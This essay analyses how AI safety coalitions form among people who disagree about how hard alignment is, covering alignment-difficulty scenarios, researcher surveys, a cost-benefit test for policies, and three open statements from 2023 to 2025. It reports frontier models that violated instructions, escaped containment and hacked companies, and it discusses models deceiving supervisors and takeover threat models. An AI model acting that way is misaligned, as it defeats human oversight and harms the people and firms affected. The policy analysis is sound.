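# Building AI safety coalitions among people who disagree about how hard alignment is

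## What people disagree about, and how they can still agree on a policy

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. People who worry about advanced AI disagree about how hard this will be. Some think present methods are largely sufficient. Others think it will take a large scientific effort, which they expect to succeed given time. A third group expects present methods to fail and wants nobody to build the most capable systems until much better methods exist.

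Bills, company commitments and open letters need backers from among people who expect very different futures. A coalition is any group of people or organisations that back the same measure, even if their reasons differ. From 2023 to 2026, campaigners, researchers and legislators tried to build coalitions around public statements, Californian bills, outside testing of AI models, company promises and calls to slow development. What each member will accept depends on how hard they think alignment is and, less obviously, on which other measures they still hope to get.

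### How hard alignment might be

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from the company that makes the Claude models, explains the alignment problem by comparison with chess. A grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves, but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's. Human experts would be in the novice's position if they supervised a system that was far more competent than they were and pursued goals that conflicted with theirs. The comparison applies most strongly to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because its supervisors could not rely on greater skill to check its work.

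Alignment difficulty is the amount of scientific work, time and caution it would take to align very capable AI. It could be anywhere from almost none to more than anyone can supply. In March 2023 Anthropic divided this range into three scenarios, which are still the most convenient way to describe the disagreement.

In the optimistic scenario, safety failures are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe because existing techniques are largely sufficient. Anthropic named two of these techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic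 scenario, the safety problem is essentially unsolvable because people cannot dictate values to a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should develop or deploy such a system.

The easy, moderate and near-impossible views correspond roughly to these scenarios. The fit is loosest for the near-impossible view, because Anthropic also described a "near-pessimistic" case, in which the right response is to halt AI progress and put the collective effort into safety research in the meantime. Most people whom journalists call doomers say something closer to this than to flat impossibility. They are talking about present methods, and they want nobody to build such systems now. The near-impossible view covers both versions, since both lead to the same policy for now.

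Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI systems exist. A weak model may behave well because its training worked, or because it does not yet understand its situation or could not deceive its supervisors if it tried. Good behaviour is expected in each case, so observing it should not much change anyone's estimate of how hard alignment is. Anthropic concluded that developers should always act as though they may be in a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario unless they have sufficient evidence that they are not.

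The dispute has lasted in large part because well-behaved models impress people who already thought alignment was easy but don't change pessimists' minds. Bad behaviour is more informative, and some had been reported by late 2026. TVW, Washington State's public-affairs broadcaster, summarised reports of frontier models that violated their instructions during testing and in some cases broke out of containment and hacked real companies. Such incidents are evidence against the view that alignment is easy. They do much less to show whether it is moderately hard or nearly impossible, because a moderate can say that testers found a fault engineers can now work on, and a pessimist can say that faults have started to appear before researchers have the understanding they need.

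### Who holds which view

The best-known organisation arguing that alignment is nearly impossible is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares leads as president. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, an International Business Times article, summarises three claims from the two men's book. First, nothing limits AI to human-level ability. Second, a system able to change its own workings will stop following the aims its developers trained into it. Third, engineers grow neural networks instead of designing them, so they have no blueprint in which to inspect what a network is planning. If all three hold, developers could not find out beforehand that a system able to outplay them had aims they did not choose.

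Soares told Scripps News that he considers the death of everyone on Earth the most likely outcome (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). His colleague Aaron Scher made a more conditional claim to TVW, that superintelligence would go catastrophically wrong if humanity built it "with our current methods and our current understanding". That condition matters for coalitions because someone who thinks alignment is impossible with today's methods may want a great deal of safety research during a halt, while someone who thinks it will always be impossible has no use for such research.

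Many researchers at the AI companies seem to hold a view closer to the moderate one, but this has to be inferred, because journalists ask them for odds and seldom ask how hard they think alignment is. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman collected several of the estimates that circulated in September 2026 in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, with no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

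A person can think disaster is likely because they despair about politics, without thinking alignment is very hard. Williams's 70% estimate sounds like MIRI's view, but it leaves room for regulation or a slowdown to reduce the danger. Someone who thought the problem was beyond human effort would have less reason to add that condition.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with current and former AI company staff, gives a clearer example of the moderate view, that the danger is serious but effort can reduce it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls absurdly high, and says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. The interviewers concede that their sample is unrepresentative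 and leans towards members of safety teams.

Executives have said similar things. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a November 2026 post by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that he strongly believes a good future with superintelligence is possible. He added that it probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path". *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reproduces a passage from September in which Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Both men treat alignment as a problem that can be solved with time and work. Both also run or help run companies that would lose a great deal if it could not be, so readers may give their views less weight.

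The view that alignment is easy is harder to attribute to specific people than the other views are. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom commentators often place in this camp, instead doubt that superintelligence of the feared kind is coming, or that it would want to take over. The question of how hard it would be to align therefore hardly arises for them.

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. He told TVW's audience that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will come to mediate what people read and hear. Pinker thinks forecasts of doom misunderstand intelligence by treating it as a single quantity that runs from animals through clever humans to something omniscient. In his account, an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and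 others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he had already described the whole discussion as "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI" and much else.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered him in an open letter in 2026. Alexander argued that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that the case for concern requires no more philosophical notion of intelligence than this. He compared the word to "bigger", which is vague when comparing a tall thin man with a short fat one, though a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. He also argued that different abilities are correlated, citing work in which a single factor accounts for about 80% of the variation in AI systems'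 benchmark scores, from grammar to software engineering. Systems may well stay uneven, but if all their abilities keep improving, even the weak ones will eventually pass the human level, and he saw no compelling reason to think progress would stop just short of it.

Alexander has the stronger case on scale. His letter cites doubts that Pinker voiced in 2019, 2022 and 2023 about how far language models would improve, and the models improved. The other half of Pinker's case is that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, and better benchmark scores do not settle what a system would want.

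Pinker's concessions are the most useful part of his dispute with Alexander for anyone trying to build a coalition. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of his letter to Alexander, reports that he admits to having underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and he wants careful safety engineering that rests on independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction at 20%, wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow down. Both could support a bill on independent oversight, though they would disagree about the international agreement.

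Some critics reject estimates of extinction risk altogether. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the right response is to challenge how the estimates are framed, since the industry has set the terms of the debate and presents its own product as awesomely powerful either way. Khlaaf's point is a strong objection to the numbers, because nobody can check a 10% chance of a unique event against a record of past cases. It is a weaker objection to precaution, because a policymaker who cannot measure a risk still has to decide how to act under it.

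### Timelines and misuse are separate questions

A timeline is an estimate of when very capable AI will arrive, which is a separate question from how hard alignment is. Someone can believe that alignment is easy and superintelligence is two years away, or that alignment is nearly impossible and superintelligence is a century away. The two beliefs interact, since a moderately hard problem that needs fifteen years of work becomes a desperate one if only three are available. But they call for different evidence, and public statements tend to combine them. When the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*), he was making a claim about both timing and difficulty. A reader who disagrees with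 him has to work out which part they reject.

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of AI to do harm. Better alignment does not remove it and can make it worse, since a system that does what its user wants will also help a user who wants a pathogen. Anthropic therefore treated misuse separately from the difficulty of alignment. In its optimistic scenario, where alignment is largely solved, it still listed intentional misuse among the main remaining dangers, along with widespread automation and shifts in international power.

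People who study AI for a living often worry more about these other dangers than about loss of control. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with safety experts from 2023 and early 2024, found that seven accepted the story of takeover by a misaligned AI to some degree and two explicitly rejected it. Some interviewees stressed instability, extreme inequality or the slow decay of human institutions. The interviewer did not raise every theme with every expert, so the counts are minimums, and nobody from MIRI took part. The interviews still show that safety experts, whom outsiders see as a single camp, disagreed about which dangers to worry about.

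### What the surveys of researchers show

The largest body of data comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has polled published AI researchers since 2016 and released its fourth round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysts kept 1,580 respondents after removing people invited in error.

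In the most quoted question, respondents estimate the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. In the new round, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% from the previous round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers. When AI Impacts pooled three wordings of the question in the new round, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

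AI Impacts collected these answers in December 2024, so they predate the events of 2025 and 2026. Its analysts think the sample probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it was drawn from. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the 2023 round, arguing that the question's framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. People also misquote the result. Scher told TVW that the median view among those surveyed was "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", but the question also covered disempowerment, so the 10% includes futures in which humanity survives but loses power.

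Changing the wording of the question shifts the survey's timelines even more. Respondents gave 2042 as the year when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, compared with 2061 in the 2016 round. But they gave 2098 as the year when all occupations could be automated. The two questions are nearly the same, and the 56-year gap between the answers is a reason to be careful about basing a policy on either date.

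The survey does not measure alignment difficulty, because an estimate of catastrophe multiplies several probabilities: that very capable AI arrives, that alignment then fails, and that nobody stops the failing system in time. Suppose one researcher is certain such AI will arrive and gives alignment a 10% chance of failing, while another gives arrival a 10% chance and is certain alignment would then fail. If neither expects anyone to stop the failing system, both will put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. The first holds something close to the moderate view. The second agrees with MIRI about what would happen but doubts that it will happen soon, and one impressive new model could persuade that researcher to support a halt.

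When asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9% between the last two rounds. But 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety. A year earlier, Grace and colleagues also found disagreement about pace and broad agreement that safety research deserved higher priority. A proposal to fund safety research can therefore win a large majority even among people who disagree about slowing down.

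More of them also worry about false information and manipulation than about an AI with the wrong goals. Portfolio reports that 83% saw the easier spread of false information, such as deepfakes, as a cause for substantial or extreme concern in the next thirty years. The share was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46% for a powerful AI with wrongly set goals.

Opinion on pace may have moved since 2024, but the newer evidence is weak. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, covers an online poll of 103 researchers that Cybernews ran in the first days of October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, and most thought the main risks came from how people use AI. A month later, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half favored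 slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same poll, with those who wanted to stop added to those who wanted to slow down. With samples of a hundred, either figure could be off by ten points from chance alone, and the researchers who chose to answer in a month when AI risk was on the front pages may not be representative.

### Agreement without shared reasons

In law, people who disagree about the reasons for a decision have long settled on a concrete action and left their deeper disagreement unresolved. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement. The philosopher John Rawls described a related idea, the overlapping consensus, in which people with apparently inconsistent moral and religious doctrines agree on principles of justice for their political community, and each endorses those principles from within their own doctrine.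 Sunstein's agreements, by contrast, can be limited to a single ruling or rule and leave principles unaddressed.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied the idea to AI policy and set two conditions for using it. The disagreement has to be relatively intractable, either because no decisive answer is in sight or because nobody has time to reason it through, and some shared practical problem has to be urgent. The paper notes that such agreements helped produce the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It also describes three other expert communities. Nanotechnologists quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and missed a chance to shape how politicians approached their field. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on shared standards for recombinant DNA research. Opponents of missile defence kept a high level of consensus on concrete goals and prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic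 Missile Treaty of 1972. These cases were chosen to illustrate the paper's argument, so they don't prove it, but they make it plausible that legislators pay more attention to a community that makes a single request than to several that quarrel.

Stix and Maas wanted to bridge a different divide, between people concerned with near-term harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and people concerned about the long-term effects of much more capable AI. The divide was still there after their paper. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes an "identity-based conflict" between the same two groups after an open letter in March 2023 called for a pause in training. Stix and Maas could list measures that serve both of these groups, including norms for publishing research that others might misuse, limits on military AI, and protection of public debate against AI-made disinformation.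 On disinformation, for example, someone worried about propaganda this year and someone worried that by 2050 people will be unable to tell what is true want much the same law.

People who disagree about how hard alignment is have fewer measures they can all accept without a sacrifice than the near-term and long-term camps do. Those camps care about different problems, so a measure that helps with one usually harms the other only by drawing attention away from it. People who think alignment is easy and people who think it is nearly impossible disagree about what a given measure does to the same problem. A halt that the second group thinks necessary for survival seems to the first an enormous sacrifice for almost no benefit. The two conditions of Stix and Maas still hold, since nobody expects to settle alignment difficulty soon and most of the parties think that something needs doing.

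An incompletely theorized agreement may be brittle. Because the parties skip the reasons for their agreement, they never work out when it would stop holding, and in a fast-changing field it can break down suddenly over a question nobody thought to ask. A coalition that disagrees about the difficulty of alignment is especially vulnerable, since one alarming incident can change what half its members want.

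Parties who hurry to agree on one policy may also end a debate that would have led them both to prefer another. Stix and Maas admitted that their own proposal assumes that AI issues are urgent and that the underlying debates are stuck, and others may contest both assumptions.

The remaining danger is that an agreement will be too vague. Their example of a real agreement is a certification scheme with named safety tests. They contrast it with the maxim that developers should ensure responsible AI development, which everybody can sign because it doesn't commit them to anything. They called this the worst of both worlds because the parties forgo arguing about their principles and gain no policy in return. Their remedy is to tie every such agreement to a concrete, actionable measure. This makes it harder to keep a coalition broad, because each concrete detail gives somebody a reason to leave.

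### A test for support

A little arithmetic shows which measures can carry people who disagree this much. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if nobody adopts the policy, *r* the share of that risk which the policy removes, *L* the loss if catastrophe happens and *c* the cost of the policy. A person who weighs expected gains against costs should support the policy if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

The figures in this example are invented to show how the test works. The loss is 100 units for everyone. Someone who thinks alignment is easy puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, a moderate puts it at 20%, and someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible puts it at 90%.

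A transparency requirement obliges companies to publish safety plans, test results or incidents, without requiring any set level of safety. Its cost is low, at 0.1, but the three people disagree about how much it achieves. If alignment is easy, most of the remaining risk comes from carelessness, and publishing this information is a good way to expose it, so the rule might remove 20% of a small risk. If present methods are bound to fail, a company can publish an honest plan, follow it fully and still lose control of its AI, so the rule removes perhaps 0.5% of a large risk. The moderate's estimate is 5%.

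A halt to frontier development is a different kind of measure. Suppose it loses 30 units of value, mostly because benefits arrive late or never, and removes 60% of the risk whichever view of alignment's difficulty is right.

| View | Chance of catastrophe | Risk removed by the transparency rule | Net value of the transparency rule | Net value of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 20% | +0.1 | −29.4 |
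| Moderate | 20% | 5% | +0.9 | −18 |
| Near-impossible | 90% | 0.5% | +0.35 | +24 |

For the moderate, the transparency rule has an expected gain of 0.2 × 0.05 × 100 = 1 unit and a loss of 0.1, for a net gain of 0.9. The halt has an expected gain of 0.2 × 0.6 × 100 = 12 and a loss of 30, for a net loss of 18. All three people support the transparency rule, so it is a no-regret measure for this coalition, meaning that it has a positive expected net gain on every member's view. Only the person who thinks alignment is nearly impossible supports the halt.

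Everyone supports the rule because its cost is low, but the net benefit is small for each of them. If the pessimist decided that published safety plans remove 0.1% of the risk instead of 0.5%, the benefit would drop to 0.09, slightly less than the cost, and the pessimist would be right to oppose the rule. At these costs, the halt is worthwhile for anyone whose *p* exceeds 50%, which is 30 divided by 60. The median AI Impacts respondent is far below that threshold at 10%, Irving's estimate is at it, and Williams's is above it at 70%. If the halt cost half as much, the threshold would fall to 25%, and 26% of the surveyed researchers gave an estimate at least that high. People who argue about a halt as though they disagreed only about doom may also disagree about what the halt would cost.

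The test counts only the reduction in catastrophic risk, but a measure may bring other benefits. Pinker could assign almost no probability to an AI takeover and still favour independent oversight because it helps against bioterrorism. The arithmetic can include that benefit by subtracting it from the measure's cost. Such benefits can help a coalition reach people who reject the idea of superintelligence. The test also assumes that everyone is willing to put a number on *p*, which Khlaaf and others would refuse to do, and that legislators would decide on each policy separately.

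### When a modest measure crowds out a stronger one

Passing a modest AI law can make a stronger one less likely, because legislators may feel that they have dealt with AI and voters may stop asking for more. This is a loss for people who support the modest law but would prefer the stronger one.

In the invented example, someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible values a halt at 24 units and the transparency rule at 0.35. If passing the rule lowers the chance of a halt by *d*, that person loses 24 × *d*, which exceeds the gain once *d* is above 0.35 / 24, or about 1.5 percentage points. A pessimist who believes the rule would cut the chance of a halt from 10% to 8% should therefore oppose it, while agreeing with its supporters that it does some good. Outsiders may see this opposition as purism even when it follows from the pessimist's estimates.

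For the other two, the risk is the opposite one, that a transparency law might make a halt more likely by creating a regulator or publicising alarming test results. The optimist, who thinks alignment is easy, gains only 0.1 from the law and would lose 29.4 from a halt, so should oppose the law if it raises the chance of a halt by more than about a third of a percentage point. The moderate can tolerate a rise of up to 5 percentage points. All three will stay in the coalition only if each believes the law will have little effect on the chance of a halt. Their reasons for believing this can differ, but a sponsor who reassures the optimist that the law is not a first step towards a halt also confirms the pessimist's fear.

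In June 2026, a federal bill presented safety advocates with a trade-off. The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, contained much that they had long wanted, and Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far. It would have required frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, to hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether they keep to their own safety plans and whether those plans are adequate against catastrophic risks. In exchange, the draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. During that time, states could not have strengthened their own frontier safety laws, and every further attempt would have had to go through Congress, which had yet to pass anything of the kind.

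The advocates disagreed about whether the bill was worth three years without stronger state laws. Supporters could point to the policy writer Anton Leicht, who argued that the bill would start building the federal machinery needed to govern AI, and that holding out for a better law from a Democratic Congress would lose time. Opponents thought three years was too much to give up. The two sides could agree about how hard alignment is and still differ, as they did, over how likely stronger laws were to pass if the bill failed and how much danger would build up in the meantime.

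## Three open statements: who signed in 2023 and who refused in 2025

An open statement is the easiest kind of coalition to join, because most signatories contribute only their names. Three statements on advanced AI drew wide attention between 2023 and 2025. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the MIT physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, published a letter asking for a six-month pause. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a single sentence about the risk of extinction, which the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement asking for a prohibition on superintelligence. Tegmark (2025), in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, reports that he offered this statement to every American frontier AI chief executive and that none of them signed.

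### What each text asks for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared, externally audited safety protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research, among other measures. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it was not asking anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

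Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is almost as short, but it contains a demand and two conditions for dropping it.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
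|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| Who should act | AI labs; governments, if the labs cannot arrange a pause quickly | Nobody named | Nobody named |
| When it ends | After at least six months | No end point | After broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in |
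| Dangers named | Propaganda, lost jobs, nonhuman minds that replace people, loss of control | Extinction | Economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security risks, possible extinction |

Both short statements have a preamble about creating common knowledge, which exists when people hold a view and also know that others hold it. The Center for AI Safety wanted people to know how many experts take the most severe risks seriously, and the Future of Life Institute wanted them to know how many oppose a rush to superintelligence. Someone can take the risk very seriously and still think their own company should build superintelligence first.

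### Who signed

Fortune (2023) reported a week after the pause letter's date that more than 1,100 people had signed it, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

Many of the early signatories did not agree with the letter. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a student paper from MIT that has not been peer reviewed, Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 of them, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory had not read all of it. The respondents signed because they thought development was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the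 public to notice. Peter Reiner, a professor in a psychiatry department, thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. The sample is small and may not be typical, but it shows that people may sign even a specific demand without expecting it to succeed or sharing the reasons behind it.

The extinction statement had far fewer but more powerful signatories. DailyAI (2023) reported 350 on 30 May, the day of release. The Center for AI Safety's staff verified signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the heads of two smaller developers, Inflection AI and Stability AI. The two most cited computer scientists in the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also signed, as did Bill Gates, a US congressman and several Chinese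 academics. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed but none from Meta, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, a launch-day forum post. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, did not sign either.

By October 2025 the mix of signatories had changed. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex beside Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The institute's launch release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, also named the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope and five Nobel laureates. Hinton and Bengio signed again. The statement had more than 32,000 signatures within days, and the institute's list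 of open letters showed 134,015 by August 2026. The statement's website has shown a lower figure, 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

Alongside the statement, the institute also released a poll of Americans, in which 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Based on this, Tegmark claimed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But almost a third of respondents were in neither group, and some of them may not have had a view.

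### Why company heads and their critics could sign the same sentence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks current methods will lead to everyone's death, signed the same sentence as Altman. He told Fast Company, in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, that the sentence sounds true both to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control and to someone who thinks AI will kill everyone by default. He called this "a tent large enough to include me".

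The statement drew a wide range of signatories because it ranks a risk but names no action, so each signatory can supply the policy. Amodei could read it as a reason for a careful company to keep developing frontier AI, and Yudkowsky as a reason to shut that development down. Signing had almost no downside, so almost any worry about extinction was enough to justify it.

Critics suspected that the companies benefited from signing. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, pointed out that the industry leaders who signed were the people best placed to reduce the danger. They argued that the regulations these leaders had proposed against future rogue systems would further entrench the leaders' own power, and compared them to people who sell fire and expect the public to trust them as firefighters. The criticism fits the company heads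 better than it fits Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about the risks. But it shows why the companies' signatures were poor evidence that they would accept any particular restriction.

Stix and Maas warned in 2021 against agreements too vague to commit anyone, and the Center for AI Safety's sentence is too vague to commit its signatories to any policy. But the Center had a smaller aim, to make the most severe risks easier to discuss, so it is fairer to ask whether the signatories at least agreed about the risk.

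### Whether the 2023 statement was a conflationary alliance

People can form an alliance around a word they understand differently. Andrew Critch called this a conflationary alliance in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Between 2008 and 2018 he informally asked roughly thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". Their answers included introspection, being awake, the experience of pleasure and pain, and the sense of where one's body is. When he told people what others had answered, more than 80% seemed surprised. But nearly all of them agreed that consciousness was valuable.

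In Critch's account, such an alliance grows "because of the confusion of meanings, not in spite of it". If someone defines the word precisely, the alliance splits into factions that each care about one of its meanings, so a lasting alliance has to resist clarification, whether or not its members intend this. He suggested that "alignment" and "safety" may work the same way, but did not argue for this. He was reporting his interviews from memory. One reader objected that his method could not support his conclusion about consciousness, but the definition is useful even if the objection is right.

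It also separates Critch's idea from Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreement, whose parties know that they disagree. Members of a conflationary alliance agree on a word without realizing that they mean different things by it.

The clearest evidence that the 2023 statement was conflationary comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who signed it and was startled by the headlines. Two days after the launch, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the sentence to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear war, and deserved at least as much effort as future pandemics. He admitted that he should have focused on the word "extinction", and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements. This fits Critch's theory, which predicts that a member will leave when somebody clarifies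 the meaning.

Yudkowsky's signature is evidence on the other side, because he knew that people with much milder views could sign, and he signed for that reason. Nothing suggests that he and Altman misunderstood each other about whether to build the technology. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan believed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off, though they did not cite a survey. If they were right, many of the signatories would be closer to Schneier than to Yudkowsky.

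On this evidence, the statement was a conflationary alliance among some of its less prominent signatories, while the most prominent knew they were agreeing on very little. People who read the list were probably more confused than those who signed it. Tegmark finds that most people, including top decision-makers, still sort everyone as either for AI or against it. A politician who saw Altman, Amodei and Yudkowsky on one list could easily have concluded that they wanted the same thing done.

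### Why people refused in 2025

In Tegmark's account, none of the chief executives gives a reason for not signing. One plausible motive is that signing would have meant calling for a ban on their own company's plan, since the statement's preamble describes superintelligence as the stated goal of many leading AI companies.

The reasons on record for refusing to sign come from readers who replied to Tegmark on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. One of them, who wrote as an OpenAI employee, supported thoughtful regulation but found the statement vague and expected it to lead to bad laws. He said there was no agreed definition of superintelligence and no agreed way to tell work on it from work on AI in general.

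The institute's documents partly support his point. The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch release requires only "most." A system that significantly outperformed everyone on three quarters of cognitive tasks would meet the release's definition but not the statement's.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raised the same objection in a debate with Tegmark, which Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball expects that by about 2030 a system could have largely solved mathematics and could write code and reason about law better than any of the debaters, without endangering anyone. He argued that a ban based on a legal definition of superintelligence would probably cover that system too.

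Tegmark gave two answers to the definition problem. In an earlier exchange with Ball, he said that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and that lawyers can work out the wording once the political will exists. In the debate, he said that the law needs no definition of superintelligence. A regulator would list harms that society will not accept, such as helping terrorists make bioweapons, and each company would have to show independent experts that its system was safe enough, as drug companies do. Ball replied that this was a licensing regime, not a ban on superintelligence. Tegmark's second answer removes the need for a definition, but Ball is right that it changes the policy, because such a licensing rule could apply to models that nobody would call superintelligent.

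The OpenAI employee also expected a prohibition to drive companies or nations to work in secret, and he thinks AI will go well only if development is transparent. Ball feared that a ban would give some specially approved group a monopoly, because he argued that somebody has to build at least large parts of superintelligence to find out whether it is safe.

Another reader replied to the employee that the statement mentions no law or means of enforcement. The Asilomar biologists needed no legislation for their moratorium. Space agencies follow voluntary guidelines against contaminating other planets, and reporters generally choose not to name victims of sexual assault. On this reading, the signatories agree on a goal and leave the means open.

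The reply is accurate about the wording, but it does not remove the worry. "Prohibition" is a strange word for a voluntary norm, and Tegmark describes the statement as a step towards laws and binding standards. People could also break a norm in secret if nobody checks compliance. The reply works better as an argument that people who share the goal could sign now and argue about enforcement later.

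Another reader, who had signed the 2023 statement, objected to the condition of public support but would happily have signed this one if it had asked only for scientific consensus on safety. After decades of living in California, this reader distrusted direct democracy and did not want polls or votes to decide the matter. The reader listed things that were once unpopular but turned out well, such as the smallpox vaccine and seatbelt laws. A supporter of the statement answered that public buy-in need not mean a referendum, only that humanity at large has some collective say. The reader agreed that the text doesn't require direct democracy, but thought it was the most likely way to measure what people want.

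Ball's reaction shows how hard it is to predict what will win people over. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces an exchange in which Ball says he would have stayed silent if the signatories had said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The "until proven safe" condition troubled him because he could not see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, who imagined that the drafters had added the condition as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubts that Ball would have kept quiet.

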